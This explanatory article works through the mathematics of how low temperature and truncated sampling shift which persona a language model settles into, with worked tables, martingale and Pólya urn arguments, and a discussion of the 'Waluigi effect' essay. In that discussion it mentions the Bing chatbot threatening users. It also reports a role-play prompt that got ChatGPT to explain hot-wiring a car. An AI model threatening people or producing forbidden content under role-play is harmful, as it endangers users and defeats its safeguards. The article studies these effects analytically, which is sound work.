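# How low temperature and truncated sampling affect which persona a language model settles into

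## Background on token sampling and persona inference

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. A separate component, the sampler, uses these probabilities to pick one token. The program appends the token to the text, the model computes new probabilities for the longer text, and the sampler picks again. The text the model works from at each step is its context, so after the first step the context includes the model's own output.

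Operators often set the sampler to favour likely tokens more strongly than the model's probabilities do, either by lowering the temperature or by discarding unlikely tokens. The effect on apparent authorship is less obvious than the effect on word choice. A text contains clues about its author, and a model has to use them to predict the text well. During generation, the sampler determines which clues enter the text. If it picks likely words too often, it may also add too much evidence for whichever kind of author was already most likely, and the model may then settle on that author sooner and in more runs. Nobody appears to have tested this directly by varying the sampler while tracking the inferred author token by token. The argument relies on a derivation and on measurements of related phenomena.

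### From logits to a chosen token

At each step the network outputs one number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u))

Here z(v) is the logit of token v, and the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary. Only the differences between logits matter, since adding the same number to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the tokens before it.

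Suppose a review begins "The hotel was" and only five words can follow. Logits of 2.81, 2.12, 1.61, 0.85 and 0 give "good" a probability of 50%, "lovely" 25%, "amazing" 15%, "clean" 7% and "small" 3%. Unbiased sampling picks the next word using these probabilities unchanged.

Temperature, written T, divides the logits before the softmax:

p(v; T) = exp(z(v)/T) / Σ exp(z(u)/T)

Dividing a model's logits by the temperature T is the same as raising each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescaling so that the total is 1. At T = 0.5, the ratio between any two probabilities is squared, so if "good" was twice as likely as "lovely" at T = 1, it is now four times as likely. As T falls towards 0, sampling approaches greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. As T grows without limit, all tokens become equally likely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.7 as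 a common setting for factual tasks, 1.0 to 1.2 for creative writing, and 0 for code and mathematics.

Truncation removes unlikely tokens altogether. The case for it comes from Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2020), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, who generated text with GPT-2 Large, an early model from OpenAI. Always seeking the most probable text gave them bland and repetitive output, while drawing from the full distribution gave incoherent output. They blamed the incoherence on the tail of the distribution, tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together receive too much probability. Three truncation rules are in wide use, and each defines a candidate set C:

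- Top-k: C holds the k tokens with the highest p(v).
- Nucleus sampling, or top-p: C is the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen number p.
- Min-p: C holds every token with p(v) ≥ m × p(max), where p(max) is the probability of the most likely token and m is a chosen fraction.

The sampler then divides the probability of each token in C by the total for C and draws from the result. Applied to the hotel review, the rules give these percentages:

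| Token | Unbiased | T = 0.5 | T = 2 | Greedy | Top-k, k = 2 | Nucleus, p = 0.8 | Min-p, m = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 50 | 73.4 | 34.8 | 100 | 66.7 | 55.6 | 51.5 |
| lovely | 25 | 18.3 | 24.6 | 0 | 33.3 | 27.8 | 25.8 |
| amazing | 15 | 6.6 | 19.1 | 0 | 0 | 16.7 | 15.5 |
| clean | 7 | 1.4 | 13.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7.2 |
| small | 3 | 0.3 | 8.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Temperature changes the ratios between token probabilities, but every token remains possible as long as T is above 0. Truncation makes some tokens impossible and preserves the ratios among the rest, so "good" stays exactly twice as likely as "lovely" in the last three columns.

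The rules also differ in how they respond to the model's certainty. Top-k keeps the same number of tokens at every position, which Holtzman and colleagues thought a poor fit to language, because some positions allow hundreds of reasonable words and others only one or two. A nucleus grows and shrinks with the shape of the distribution, and so does the set of tokens min-p keeps, because its floor is a fraction, m, of the top token's probability. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) introduced min-p as a sampling method in its own right and recommends setting m between 0.05 and 0.1. With m = 0.1, a top token at 80% sets the floor at 8%, and a top token at 5% sets it at 0.5%.

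### The order of temperature and truncation

Samplers can combine these rules, and Mistral AI's *Concept Deep Dive* on samplers warns that their order affects the final distribution. Suppose the hotel review uses T = 0.5 and a nucleus of 0.8. If temperature is applied first, "good" and "lovely" together hold 91.7% of the probability, so the nucleus keeps only those two words, at 80% and 20%. If the nucleus is applied first, it also keeps "amazing", and temperature then sets the three words at 74.6%, 18.7% and 6.7%. Top-k gives the same result in either order, because temperature never changes the ranking of the tokens.

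Common software differs in whether it applies temperature before or after truncation. The documentation of vLLM, a program for serving language models, gives the order as temperature, then min-p, then top-k and top-p. The manual page for Debian's *llama-server*, part of the llama.cpp project, lists the truncation rules first by default and temperature last. Its other defaults are a temperature of 0.80, a top-k of 40, a top-p of 0.95 and a min-p of 0.05, all of which favour likely tokens.

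Applying temperature before truncation can shrink the nucleus and min-p candidate sets when T is below 1 and enlarge them when T is above 1, though it may also leave them unchanged. Nguyen and colleagues give an example at T = 3, using a sentence about rainbows and the refraction of light. Before any adjustment, the model assigns 98.3% to "light" and 1.3% to "sunlight". Temperature changes these to 34.4% and 8.1%, and min-p then keeps both words, which leaves "sunlight" at 19.1%. If min-p had come first, with any fraction in their recommended range, the threshold would have been at least 4.9% and only "light" would have remained. Readers therefore can't determine the actual distribution from an experiment report that gives a temperature and a top-p value but doesn't name the software.

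### Predicting text by inferring its author

Some reviewers would follow "The hotel was" with "good" and others with "amazing", so a predictor that could tell which kind of reviewer was writing would predict the next word better. "Simulators", a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer Janus, built a general picture of language models on this observation. It describes a model trained only to predict text as resembling a simulator that can produce many different characters, none of which should be mistaken for the model itself.

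*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) argues that a chatbot does not commit to a single character in advance, as a human actor does when learning a part. The conversation so far is compatible with a range of characters, and each new stretch of text narrows that range. The paper compares this to twenty questions. A person who plays honestly thinks of an object and answers accordingly. A chatbot told to think of an object gives answers consistent with its earlier ones, and when the user gives up, it names an object that fits them all. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well, which could not happen if it had fixed on an object at the start.

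The idea has a simple mathematical form. In what follows a persona is the kind of speaker or author that the text so far implies, with its own habits of word choice. Suppose that the training text came from several personas, that persona k wrote a share s(k) of it, and that persona k would write a given text x with probability P(x | k). Then the probability of the text across the whole collection is the sum of s(k) × P(x | k) over the personas. Dividing the probability of the text with one more token v by the probability of the text without it gives the next-token probability:

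p(v) = Σ w(k) × p(v | k)

where p(v | k) is the probability that persona k would write v next. The number w(k) is the persona weight, the probability that persona k wrote the text so far:

w(k) = s(k) × P(x | k) / Σ s(j) × P(x | j)

A perfect predictor of the collection must therefore behave as if it averaged the personas' habits using a weight for each persona, though it need not store those weights. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, give the same mixture equation for whole turns of dialogue. Their hidden variable is finer than a persona because it also covers a speaker's emotions, beliefs and goals, which can change mid-conversation. They state that the equation describes human text, and that a trained model approaches it only in the limit of representative data and complete training.

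The two groups differ on what happens inside the network. Kang and colleagues hold that training on many authors produces internal representations of the speaker's state. Shanahan and colleagues take no stance on whether characters have any explicit representation, and the algebra is valid whether or not they do.

When a new token v arrives, the weights change by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence:

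new w(k) = w(k) × p(v | k) / Σ w(j) × p(v | j)

Let the hotel review have two possible authors, a terse one with a weight of 0.6 and a gushing one with a weight of 0.4. Their habits, in percentages, average out to the five probabilities used above:

| Token | Terse reviewer | Gushing reviewer | Mixture at 0.6 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 70 | 20 | 50 |
| lovely | 15 | 40 | 25 |
| amazing | 5 | 30 | 15 |
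| clean | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| small | 3 | 3 | 3 |

If the next word is "good", the weight of the terse reviewer becomes 0.6 × 0.70 / 0.50 = 0.84. In odds, the terse reviewer started ahead by 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5 to 1, and is 3.5 times as likely to use the word, so the new odds are 1.5 × 3.5 = 5.25 to 1. If the word were "amazing" instead, the weight would drop to 0.20. "Clean" would leave it at 0.6, because both reviewers use that word equally often. Real models follow this rule only roughly.

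### Direct narrowing and feedback

A low temperature affects this review in two ways. One is direct narrowing, the loss of variety that comes from picking likelier tokens at the current step. At T = 0.5, the sampler picks "good" in 73% of runs, compared with 50% under the model's own probabilities. This narrowing would occur even if the chosen word were never fed back into the model.

But the picked token becomes part of the text the model predicts from. Suppose the review continues "The hotel was good. The room was", the two reviewers choose among the same five words with the same habits as before, and the words in between favour neither reviewer. The terse reviewer's weight is now 0.84, up from 0.6, so the model's own probability for "good" has risen from 50% to 62% before sampling. At T = 0.5, the sampler raises that 62% to 88%. If the weights had stayed at 0.6 and 0.4, the result would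 have been 73% again. The 15-point difference is feedback, the further change that occurs because the picked tokens alter the model's later predictions.

Some shift toward the terse reviewer also happens under unbiased sampling, because "good" is evidence for that persona however the word was chosen. A low temperature makes both the word and the resulting update more frequent. The context doesn't record which sampler chose a token, so the model has no direct way to discount the choice.

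Most experiments on samplers hold the temperature fixed throughout each text and then measure the variety of the finished texts, which mixes the effects of direct narrowing and feedback. Resetting the temperature to 1 halfway through a text would separate them, because direct narrowing would stop at once but feedback would continue through the words already in the context.

Variety can also mean either changes in wording and voice within a text or differences across runs, where each run is one text generated from the same prompt. For example, a hundred hotel reviews could each keep to one voice throughout, with sixty of them terse and forty gushing. Greedy decoding produces the same review a hundred times, barring small numerical differences between runs, even if the wording and voice vary a lot within that review.

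Kang and colleagues point out that a prompt that names a few traits, such as age and occupation, fits many people, so two runs from it will often produce speakers who contradict each other on everything else. They do not consider this variation an error, since each run has selected a different group of people who fit the prompt. They advise anyone who wants to continue with one such person to keep the newly revealed traits in the context, because the model stores them nowhere else.

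### Base models and post-trained models

The mixture formula assumes a model that imitates a collection of authors. That describes a base model, which is trained only to predict text. Most chatbots are post-trained models, which developers train further to follow instructions or earn reward, usually in the role of an assistant. Kang and colleagues argue that this training aims for predictability and a single consistent voice, and that it largely removes the context's influence on the speaker's personality. The context still determines other things, such as the speaker's goals.

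One study tested seven open-weight models, from 7 to 24 billion parameters, before and after instruction tuning, a form of post-training. Each model generated the human user's next turn in conversations from five collections, including Reddit threads, chats with AI systems and task-oriented dialogues between people. A model that matches the distribution of human turns should assign real human turns about the same probability as the turns it generates. The base models assigned nearly equal probability to both. The instruction-tuned versions assigned very high probability to their own output and markedly lower probability to human text.

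The models in this comparison differed in their prompts as well as their training, because the tuned models received an instruction to simulate the user while the base models only continued the dialogue. Near-equality also shows only that a base model is well calibrated on human dialogue, which it could be without containing anything like a set of personas.

Whether sampling at T = 1 counts as unbiased depends on whether the model has been post-trained. At T = 1, a good base model reproduces something close to the variety of human authors, and any lower temperature reduces that variety. A post-trained model at T = 1 also samples from its own probabilities, but post-training has already removed much of the variety. If the account of Kang and colleagues is right, the assistant persona starts with most of the weight, so a low temperature can shift little weight between personas, though it can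 still narrow the wording.

However, the assistant persona does not always remain the most likely one. Shanahan and colleagues note that a long conversation can extend or overwrite the character that a chatbot starts with, and they cite Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in February 2023 threatened some users and told others that it loved them.

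## How a biased sampler changes the inferred persona

Any token that one persona uses more often than another changes the persona weights, whichever sampler picked it. Unbiased sampling is therefore a useful baseline for seeing what a low temperature or a truncation rule adds. The calculations here assume that the model follows the mixture formula and Bayes' rule exactly.

### The weights under unbiased sampling

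A simpler example than the hotel review has two personas and two words. Persona A has a weight of 0.6 and persona B a weight of 0.4. At every step, A produces "a" with probability 0.8 and "b" with probability 0.2, while B produces "a" with probability 0.3 and "b" with probability 0.7. The model's own probability for "a" is therefore 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60.

If the next word is "a", A's weight rises to 0.48 / 0.60 = 0.80. If it is "b", A's weight falls to 0.12 / 0.40 = 0.30. Unbiased sampling produces "a" in 60% of runs and "b" in 40%, so A's average weight after one word is 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.60, the same as its starting weight.

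The same holds for any number of personas and words. Write w(z | x) for the weight of persona z after the model has read token x. Bayes' rule gives w(z | x) = w(z) × p(x | z) / p(x). Averaging over the tokens, each with its own probability p(x), gives

Σ p(x) × w(z | x) = Σ w(z) × p(x | z) = w(z)

because p(x) cancels and persona z's probabilities add up to 1. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale: its expected next value equals its present value.

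In individual runs, A's weight moves away from 0.60. After 20 words with 16 "a" and 4 "b", a typical mix for A, the odds on A are about 65,000 to 1. After 6 "a" and 14 "b", a typical mix for B, they are about 77,000 to 1 against. Given enough words, nearly every run ends with A's weight close to 1 or 0. Since the average has to stay at 0.60, about 60% of runs must settle on A and 40% on B, matching their starting weights.

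A more intuitive way to reach this result is to imagine picking a persona at random, with the weights as probabilities, and having it write the whole text. By the mixture formula, this produces each text with the same probability as sampling token by token from the model, even though the model never picks a persona.

Joseph Doob proved the general result in 1949, and Fong, Holmes and Walker (2021), in *Martingale posterior distributions*, built a method of statistical inference on it. Much like text generation, their procedure draws a new observation from the current predictions, adds it to the data, updates the predictions and repeats. In one example, they start with ten observations from a normal distribution with an unknown mean, which they estimate at 1.84. Each run then adds 1,000 simulated observations. The estimate settles at a different value in each run, and the spread of those values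 closely matches the uncertainty that Bayes' rule assigns to the mean after the first ten observations. *Bayesian Predictive Inference Beyond Martingales* (2025) restates the equivalence for exchangeable data, whose probability doesn't depend on its order.

A model can settle on one persona only if the data distinguishes it from the others. If A and B used the two words at the same rates, their weights would stay at 0.6 and 0.4. Fong and colleagues also assume that observations are independent once the underlying parameter is fixed, which isn't true of words in a text. The averaging argument still holds, because p(x | z) can depend on everything written so far. But if two reviewers differed only in how they began a review, the model would get no further evidence after the first sentence, and the weights could stay split between them.

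Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) use the martingale property to test the question in their title, *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* A model can predict the next observation directly from its data, or it can first generate more observations, add them to its prompt and then predict. The generated observations add no information beyond the original data and the model's prior, so the two predictions should agree when averaged over many repetitions. They call a disagreement an "introspective hallucination", and the models they tested sometimes showed one.

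### The dispute over the "Waluigi effect"

*The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, a 2023 essay, gave a very different account of where a conversation ends up. In its terms, which come from Nintendo games, a "luigi" is a character with the traits a developer asked for, and a "waluigi" has the opposite traits but may hide them. In the essay's example, a chatbot's prompt describes a character who hates croissants. The prompt fits a character who really does hate them, but it also fits one who is only pretending, perhaps in a story about a tyrannical breakfast regime.

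The essay conjectures that waluigis are attractors, meaning states that a conversation falls into and doesn't leave. A sincere croissant-hater would never praise croissants, so one line of praise rules out the luigi for good. No line could rule out the waluigi in the same way, because a pretender can say anything that a sincere character would say. The essay argues that a revealing line has some chance of appearing at every token, so a long enough conversation will end with a waluigi. As evidence, it cites transcripts in which the Bing chatbot became hostile and, according to the essay, never went back to being polite.

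Commenters objected that an event with some chance of happening at every step may never happen if that chance keeps shrinking. One gave a counterexample in which a luigi always outputs the same letter, while a waluigi outputs that letter half the time and a second, telltale letter the other half. Both start with a weight of 0.5. Each time the shared letter appears, the odds on the luigi double. After ten shared letters, the waluigi's weight is 1/1025, and the chance that the next letter is the telltale one is 1/2050. Even if runs continue forever, the telltale letter appears in only 50% of them, which equals the waluigi's starting weight, as the martingale result implies.

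The essay was right that evidence can arrive unevenly, since a luigi gains weight in small steps and can lose all of it at once. But these gains and losses cancel out on average. From a weight of 0.5, the luigi has a 75% chance of rising to 0.667 and a 25% chance of dropping to 0, so its expected weight is still 0.5. In the comments, the essay's author conceded that the objection was probably right about the mathematics and made a weaker claim instead, that a luigi's weight grows slowly and reversibly, while a waluigi's can jump to 100% in a single token.

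Other commenters defended the original conclusion by pointing out that a model's context window is limited. If the window holds ten letters, it contains at most ten shared letters no matter how long the luigi has behaved, so the waluigi's weight never falls below 1/1025. The telltale letter therefore has at least a 1 in 2,050 chance of appearing at every step, which makes it certain to appear eventually. The commenter who worked this out also assumed that a waluigi, once revealed, would output only the telltale letter, so the window would always contain evidence against the luigi.

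That second assumption matters as much as the window. If the waluigi kept choosing between the letters at random, it would take an average of 2,046 letters for a run of ten shared letters to push the last telltale letter out of the window and bring back the luigi. The luigi would then last about 2,050 letters before the next telltale one, so the two characters would alternate and each would produce roughly half of the text.

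A finite window can therefore favour a waluigi, but only if waluigis stay in character after they reveal themselves, and the effect can be extremely slow. In the example, each extra letter in the window doubles the wait, so with a window of 100 letters the average wait would be about 2.5 × 10^30 letters. One participant in the discussion said that waluigis seemed to appear sooner than GPT-3's window could explain. Another had never seen one appear and suspected that the published examples were cherry-picked.

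There is also little evidence that the change is permanent. Commenters on *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* pointed out that fiction has many good characters who pretend to be bad, so a rude line need not reduce a luigi's weight to zero. One of them gave ChatGPT a role-play prompt modelled on the essay's. The chatbot explained how to hot-wire a car, but it refused the next forbidden request and sounded like an assistant again. This was a single informal trial on a post-trained model. The essay's author later agreed that the switch to a waluigi isn't inevitable, and noted that a conversation can also get stuck in other ways, such as by repeating one word endlessly.

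The counterexample assumes that the sampler draws from the model's own probabilities. In that case no persona can gain weight on average unless the model drops evidence or departs from Bayes' rule. With a biased sampler, a persona can gain weight on average even if the model is perfect and has unlimited context.

### The drift formula

Let q(x) be the probability with which the sampler actually picks token x. The model updates its weights exactly as before, because nothing in the context records q. The expected weight of persona z after the next token is now Σ q(x) × w(z | x). Its present weight is Σ p(x) × w(z | x), by the martingale property. Subtracting the second from the first gives the drift, the expected change in the weight:

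expected change in w(z) = Σ [q(x) − p(x)] × w(z | x)

The difference in brackets is positive for tokens that the sampler picks too often and negative for tokens it picks too rarely. A persona gains weight on average when the over-picked tokens are evidence for it or the under-picked tokens are evidence against it. If the sampler only changes how often it picks words that all the personas use equally often, the weights don't drift.

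In the hotel review, the terse reviewer gains weight both from words the sampler picks too often and from words it picks too rarely. At T = 0.5 the sampler over-picks "good" by 23.4 percentage points, and "good" raises the terse reviewer's weight from 0.60 to 0.84. It under-picks the gushing reviewer's words, "lovely" by 6.7 points and "amazing" by 8.4, which would have lowered the weight to 0.36 and 0.20. "Clean" and "small" leave the weight at 0.60, so their lower frequency has no effect. The terse reviewer's expected weight rises by 0.106 to 0.706. The extra uses of "good" account for 0.056 of that gain, and the missing uses of "lovely" and "amazing" account for 0.050, almost half.

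Which tokens a sampler over-picks depends on the rule. For temperature, the ratio of the new probability to the old one is

q(x) / p(x) = p(x)^(1/T − 1) / Σ p(u)^(1/T)

At T = 0.5, the sampler multiplies each token's probability p(x) by p(x) / Σ p(u)², so it over-picks every token whose probability exceeds the sum of the squared probabilities. In the hotel review that sum is 34%, so "lovely" is picked less often than its original 25%, even though it is the second most likely word. Truncation preserves the ratios among the surviving tokens, so the expected weight of a persona after truncation is the average of w(z | x) over those tokens, weighted by p(x).

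With only two personas, the drift can also take this form:

expected change in w(A) = w(A) × w(B) × Σ q(x) × [p(x | A) − p(x | B)] / p(x)

The product w(A) × w(B) is largest, at 0.25, when the two personas have equal weight, and it approaches zero as either weight approaches 1. A sampler can therefore change the average weight only slightly once one persona has nearly all the weight. Most of its influence comes early, before either persona dominates.

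For the luigi and the waluigi, a low temperature works against the essay's conjecture. The shared letter always has a probability of at least 75%, and it is evidence for the luigi. At T = 0.5 the telltale letter appears in about 15% of runs, compared with 50% under unbiased sampling, and greedy decoding never produces it. A prompt that made misbehaviour the most likely continuation would reverse the effect, because a low temperature favours the most likely continuation whether or not it is good behaviour.

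### Two personas and two words

The formula gives these results for personas A and B after the first word. The last column is the entropy, −w(A) × log₂ w(A) − w(B) × log₂ w(B), which measures how undecided the model is between the two personas. It is 1 bit when the weights are equal and 0 when one persona has all the weight.

| Sampler | Chance of "a" | Expected weight of A | Expected uncertainty (bits) |
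|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first word | – | 0.600 | 0.971 |
| Unbiased | 60% | 0.600 | 0.786 |
| T = 0.5 | 69.2% | 0.646 | 0.771 |
| Greedy, or top-p at 0.5 | 100% | 0.800 | 0.722 |

Top-p at 0.5 matches greedy decoding here because "a" has a probability of 60%, which exceeds the 0.5 threshold on its own. At T = 0.5, the sampler picks "a" 9.2 percentage points too often. An "a" leaves A's weight 0.5 higher than a "b" does, so the drift toward A is 0.092 × 0.5 = 0.046. A temperature above 1 would cause drift in the opposite direction.

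Most of the fall in uncertainty occurs without any bias. One word from an unbiased sampler removes 0.185 bits on average. Setting T to 0.5 removes only another 0.015, and greedy decoding another 0.064. The bias more clearly affects which persona is favoured. An experiment that measured only a model's confidence about its speaker could easily miss the effect at T = 0.5. Recording the favoured persona as well would improve the chance of finding it.

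The choice of sampler also affects how much the weights vary across runs. After one unbiased word, A has a weight of 0.80 in 60% of runs and 0.30 in the other 40%. After one greedy word, A has a weight of 0.80 in every run, because greedy decoding eliminates the runs in which B would have taken the lead.

The second word depends on the first:

| First two words | Weight of A afterwards | Chance, unbiased | Chance, T = 0.5 | Chance, greedy |
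|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, a | 0.914 | 42% | 58.5% | 100% |
| a, b | 0.533 | 18% | 10.7% | 0% |
| b, a | 0.533 | 18% | 12.3% | 0% |
| b, b | 0.109 | 22% | 18.4% | 0% |
| Expected weight of A | | 0.600 | 0.678 | 0.914 |

At T = 0.5, the expected weight of A rises from 0.600 to 0.646 after one word and to 0.678 after two. The second increase is the average of a rise when the first word is "a" and a fall when it is "b". After an "a", A's weight is 0.80 and the model gives "a" a probability of 70%. The sampler raises this to 84.5%, which increases A's expected weight to 0.855. After a "b", A's weight is 0.30 and "b" is now the more likely word, at 55%. The sampler raises this to 59.9%, which reduces A's expected weight to 0.279.

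The drift is therefore towards whichever persona is supported by the word the sampler currently over-picks. A single early word can change which persona that is, so the drift isn't always towards the one that began ahead. In this example, A gains on average because the first word is more often "a", and because the push towards A after an "a" (0.055) is stronger than the push away from it after a "b" (0.021). Two steps are too few to show whether one persona eventually takes over permanently.

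In the table's middle rows, "a, b" and "b, a" are equally likely under unbiased sampling but not at T = 0.5, although both leave A with the same weight. If A and B had fixed word probabilities, changing their starting weights could not produce this difference, because each persona would be equally likely to say the two words in either order. A low temperature is therefore not equivalent to starting the model with a different mix of such personas.

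The difference arises because the sampler applies temperature separately at each step. If it applied temperature once to whole texts, it would square the four unbiased chances in the table and rescale them. The two middle rows would then stay equal, and A's expected weight would be 0.694 instead of 0.678. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) explains that practical systems don't do this because the rescaling would require a sum over every possible text. It also shows, using a toy model with a two-token vocabulary, that raising the temperature at each step can lower the entropy of whole texts. A result for a single step therefore may not hold for a full text.

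*Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages* (2026) applies temperature at each step in the same way to a synthetic language whose true token probabilities are known. At T = 1 the procedure reproduces the language exactly. No trained network is involved, so any change at another temperature must come from the sampler. The calculations for A and B also separate the sampler's effect from model error. The model in those calculations makes perfect predictions for text that A and B wrote themselves, but it still drifts when the sampler picks "a" too often.

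### What a greedy text reveals about its speaker

Suppose that a person who is either A or B wrote the opening of a text, and that the opening makes A 60% likely. A program then continues it with greedy decoding, and a reader who knows this wants to work out who wrote the opening. The next word will be "a" if the writer was A, and it will also be "a" if the writer was B, because greedy decoding considers only the opening and the model's probabilities. Both likelihoods are 1, so Bayes' rule gives

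0.6 × 1 / (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1) = 0.6

and the reader has learned nothing. A hundred more greedy words would add nothing either. With a copy of the model, the reader could have worked out the whole continuation before seeing it.

The model arrives at 0.80 because it treats the word as one that A would have chosen with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.3. These likelihoods are correct for text that a single persona wrote throughout, and a model that learned to predict human writing had good reason to learn them. They are wrong for a word that a sampler chose from the average of the two personas' distributions.

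The sampler only receives the personas' combined probabilities, in which "a" leads "b" by 60 to 40, so it outputs "a" even when B wrote the opening. If each persona instead picked its own most likely word, A would always say "a" and B would always say "b", and one word would identify the speaker.

An unbiased continuation gives the reader no further evidence about who wrote the opening, since the program again draws from the same combined probabilities whether A or B wrote it. The model's weight for A still moves to 0.80 in some runs and 0.30 in others, but the average stays at 0.60, so the errors cancel. Under greedy decoding, every run moves to 0.80, so the errors can't cancel. At T = 0.5, they cancel only in part. The informed reader stays at 0.60, while the model's average weight for A reaches 0.646 after one word and 0.678 after two.

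## Whether one persona takes over for good in a long text

At T = 0.5, persona A gained weight on average over the first two words, but B took the lead in some runs. Over a longer text, either persona can keep a lead. When A has nearly all the weight, the model gives "a" a probability close to 80%, which the sampler raises to 94%. When B has nearly all the weight, the model gives "b" a probability close to 70%, which the sampler raises to 84%. The leading persona therefore gets more supporting words than it would under unbiased sampling, and with probability 1 the run eventually locks in on A or B.

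When there are two personas with fixed habits, one eventually takes over even under unbiased sampling, and a low temperature changes only which one and how soon. Temperature matters more when personas differ by degree, because text produced by unbiased sampling can then stay varied indefinitely.

### Personas that differ by degree

Suppose a reviewer calls every small hotel room either "cosy" or "snug". Each possible rate of saying "cosy", such as 10%, 63% or 100%, is a separate persona, and all rates are equally likely at the start. If the review has used "cosy" twice and "snug" once, Bayes' rule gives "cosy" a 3 in 5 chance of being the next choice. In general, each word's probability is its count plus one, divided by the total count plus two, so the model only needs the two counts to predict the next choice.

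This predictor behaves exactly like a Pólya urn. The urn might start with three red balls and two blue ones. At each step, someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. Franchini (2025), in *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth*, reviews this family of models and derives that averaging over all the possible rates gives the urn's probabilities, where the starting balls represent the prior together with any text already written.

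Temperature turns this into an urn with feedback. Since the sampler raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales, an urn with R red and B blue balls gives red a chance of

R^(1/T) / (R^(1/T) + B^(1/T))

In other words, each colour's chance is proportional to its count raised to the power 1/T. Gottfried and Grosskinsky (2023), in *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback*, set out what happens in the long run. If the power is above 1, one colour eventually gets every draw. If it is exactly 1, both colours keep coming up and their shares settle at a random mix. If it is below 1, the shares become equal, whatever the urn held at the start. For the urn with three red balls and two blue ones, this gives:

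| | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Chance that the next ball is red | 69% | 60% | 55% |
| Chance that blue never comes up again | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Red's share in the long run | 100% in about 80% of runs, 0% in the rest | Random, averaging 60% | 50% |

The third row is the product of the chances of each red in an unbroken series. At T = 1 the product is 3/5 × 4/6 × 5/7 and so on, which shrinks towards 0. At T = 0.5 it is 9/13 × 16/20 × 25/29 and so on, and these factors approach 1 so quickly that the product never falls below 0.23. So at T = 0.5, the reviewer who has written "snug" once never writes it again in nearly a quarter of runs.

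At T = 1 the model still gradually settles on one author, but that author may say "cosy" 63% of the time. At T = 0.5 it can only settle on a reviewer who always says "cosy" or one who always says "snug". These were the two extremes of the original range of personas, and neither had any special weight in the prior.

### Why the threshold is at T = 1

Gottfried and Grosskinsky explain the threshold by replacing the urn with a race in which each colour gains balls at random times, independently of the other. While a colour holds k balls, its average wait for the next one is 1/k^(1/T). Red's next ball then has the same chance of arriving before blue's as red has of being drawn next from the urn, so the order of arrivals follows the same probabilities as the order of draws.

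At T = 0.5, red's average waits are 1/9, 1/16, 1/25 and so on, which add up to about 0.39. Blue starts with one ball fewer, and its waits add up to about 0.64. Because these totals are finite, each colour would collect infinitely many balls in a finite time. All the urn's draws happen before the first colour reaches that point, so the other colour gets only a finite number of balls. At T = 1, red's waits are 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and so on. Their sum grows without limit, so neither colour collects infinitely many balls in a finite time, and both keep gaining balls.

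The waits are random, so the colour with the shorter expected total wait does not always win. When red starts with three balls against two, it wins about 80% of races at T = 0.5. From the same start at T = 1, red ends up with the larger share in 69% of runs.

The number of balls at the start also matters. If red starts with 30 balls to 20, its share is again 60%, but an approximation for large urns that Gottfried and Grosskinsky cite gives it a 99% chance of winning. They conclude that the first steps of the process decide the winner. If a text behaves like the urn, a habit that leads 3 to 2 after a few sentences could easily lose, but it will almost certainly win if it leads 30 to 20 after several pages.

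### How long a takeover takes

It can take a very long time for one word to take over when T is only a little below 1. Suppose a text has chosen "cosy" 550 times and "snug" 450 times. With counts this large, chance matters less and the race gives a typical path. At T = 0.5, the lead grows to 60–40 by about 2,100 choices and to 95–5 by about 47,000. At T = 0.8, it takes about 17,000 choices to reach 60–40 and more than 100 million to reach 95–5. Each choice is a use of one of the two words, and most texts have few of those per page.

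The losing colour can also keep winning draws for much longer than the typical path suggests. In *Tails of explosive birth processes and applications to non-linear Pólya urns*, Gottfried and Großkinsky (2024) show that, for large x, the chance that it ends with more than x balls falls in proportion to x^(1 − 1/T). At T = 0.5, doubling x halves this chance, a decline so slow that the loser's average final count is infinite. At T = 0.8, x has to grow sixteenfold to halve the chance. The paper notes the apparent paradox that losing colours with weak feedback are the most likely to win many draws. Under strong feedback, a colour that loses has usually done so while its count was still small.

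At a common setting such as T = 0.8, the theorem therefore predicts little about a text of ordinary length. Seeing no takeover in a few thousand generated words would not refute the urn model. If a takeover does happen within such a text, it most likely began while the counts were small.

### Exclusion by truncation

Truncation can make one colour take over for good at T = 1, but in a different way. With top-p at 0.9, the sampler drops blue as soon as red's share reaches 90%, because red then fills the nucleus alone. Every later ball is red, so blue's share keeps falling and blue can never return. Starting from three red balls and two blue, the quickest way for this to happen is fifteen reds in a row, which has a 3.5% chance. Including slower routes, blue drops out in about 9% of runs and red in a little under 1%. In the remaining 90% or so, neither share ever falls to 10%, and both colours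 keep coming up forever.

A temperature below 1 thus makes a takeover certain, but the losing colour can still be drawn at any step before the end. Top-p sampling at T = 1 makes a takeover possible, and the takeover becomes irreversible once the sampler drops the losing colour.

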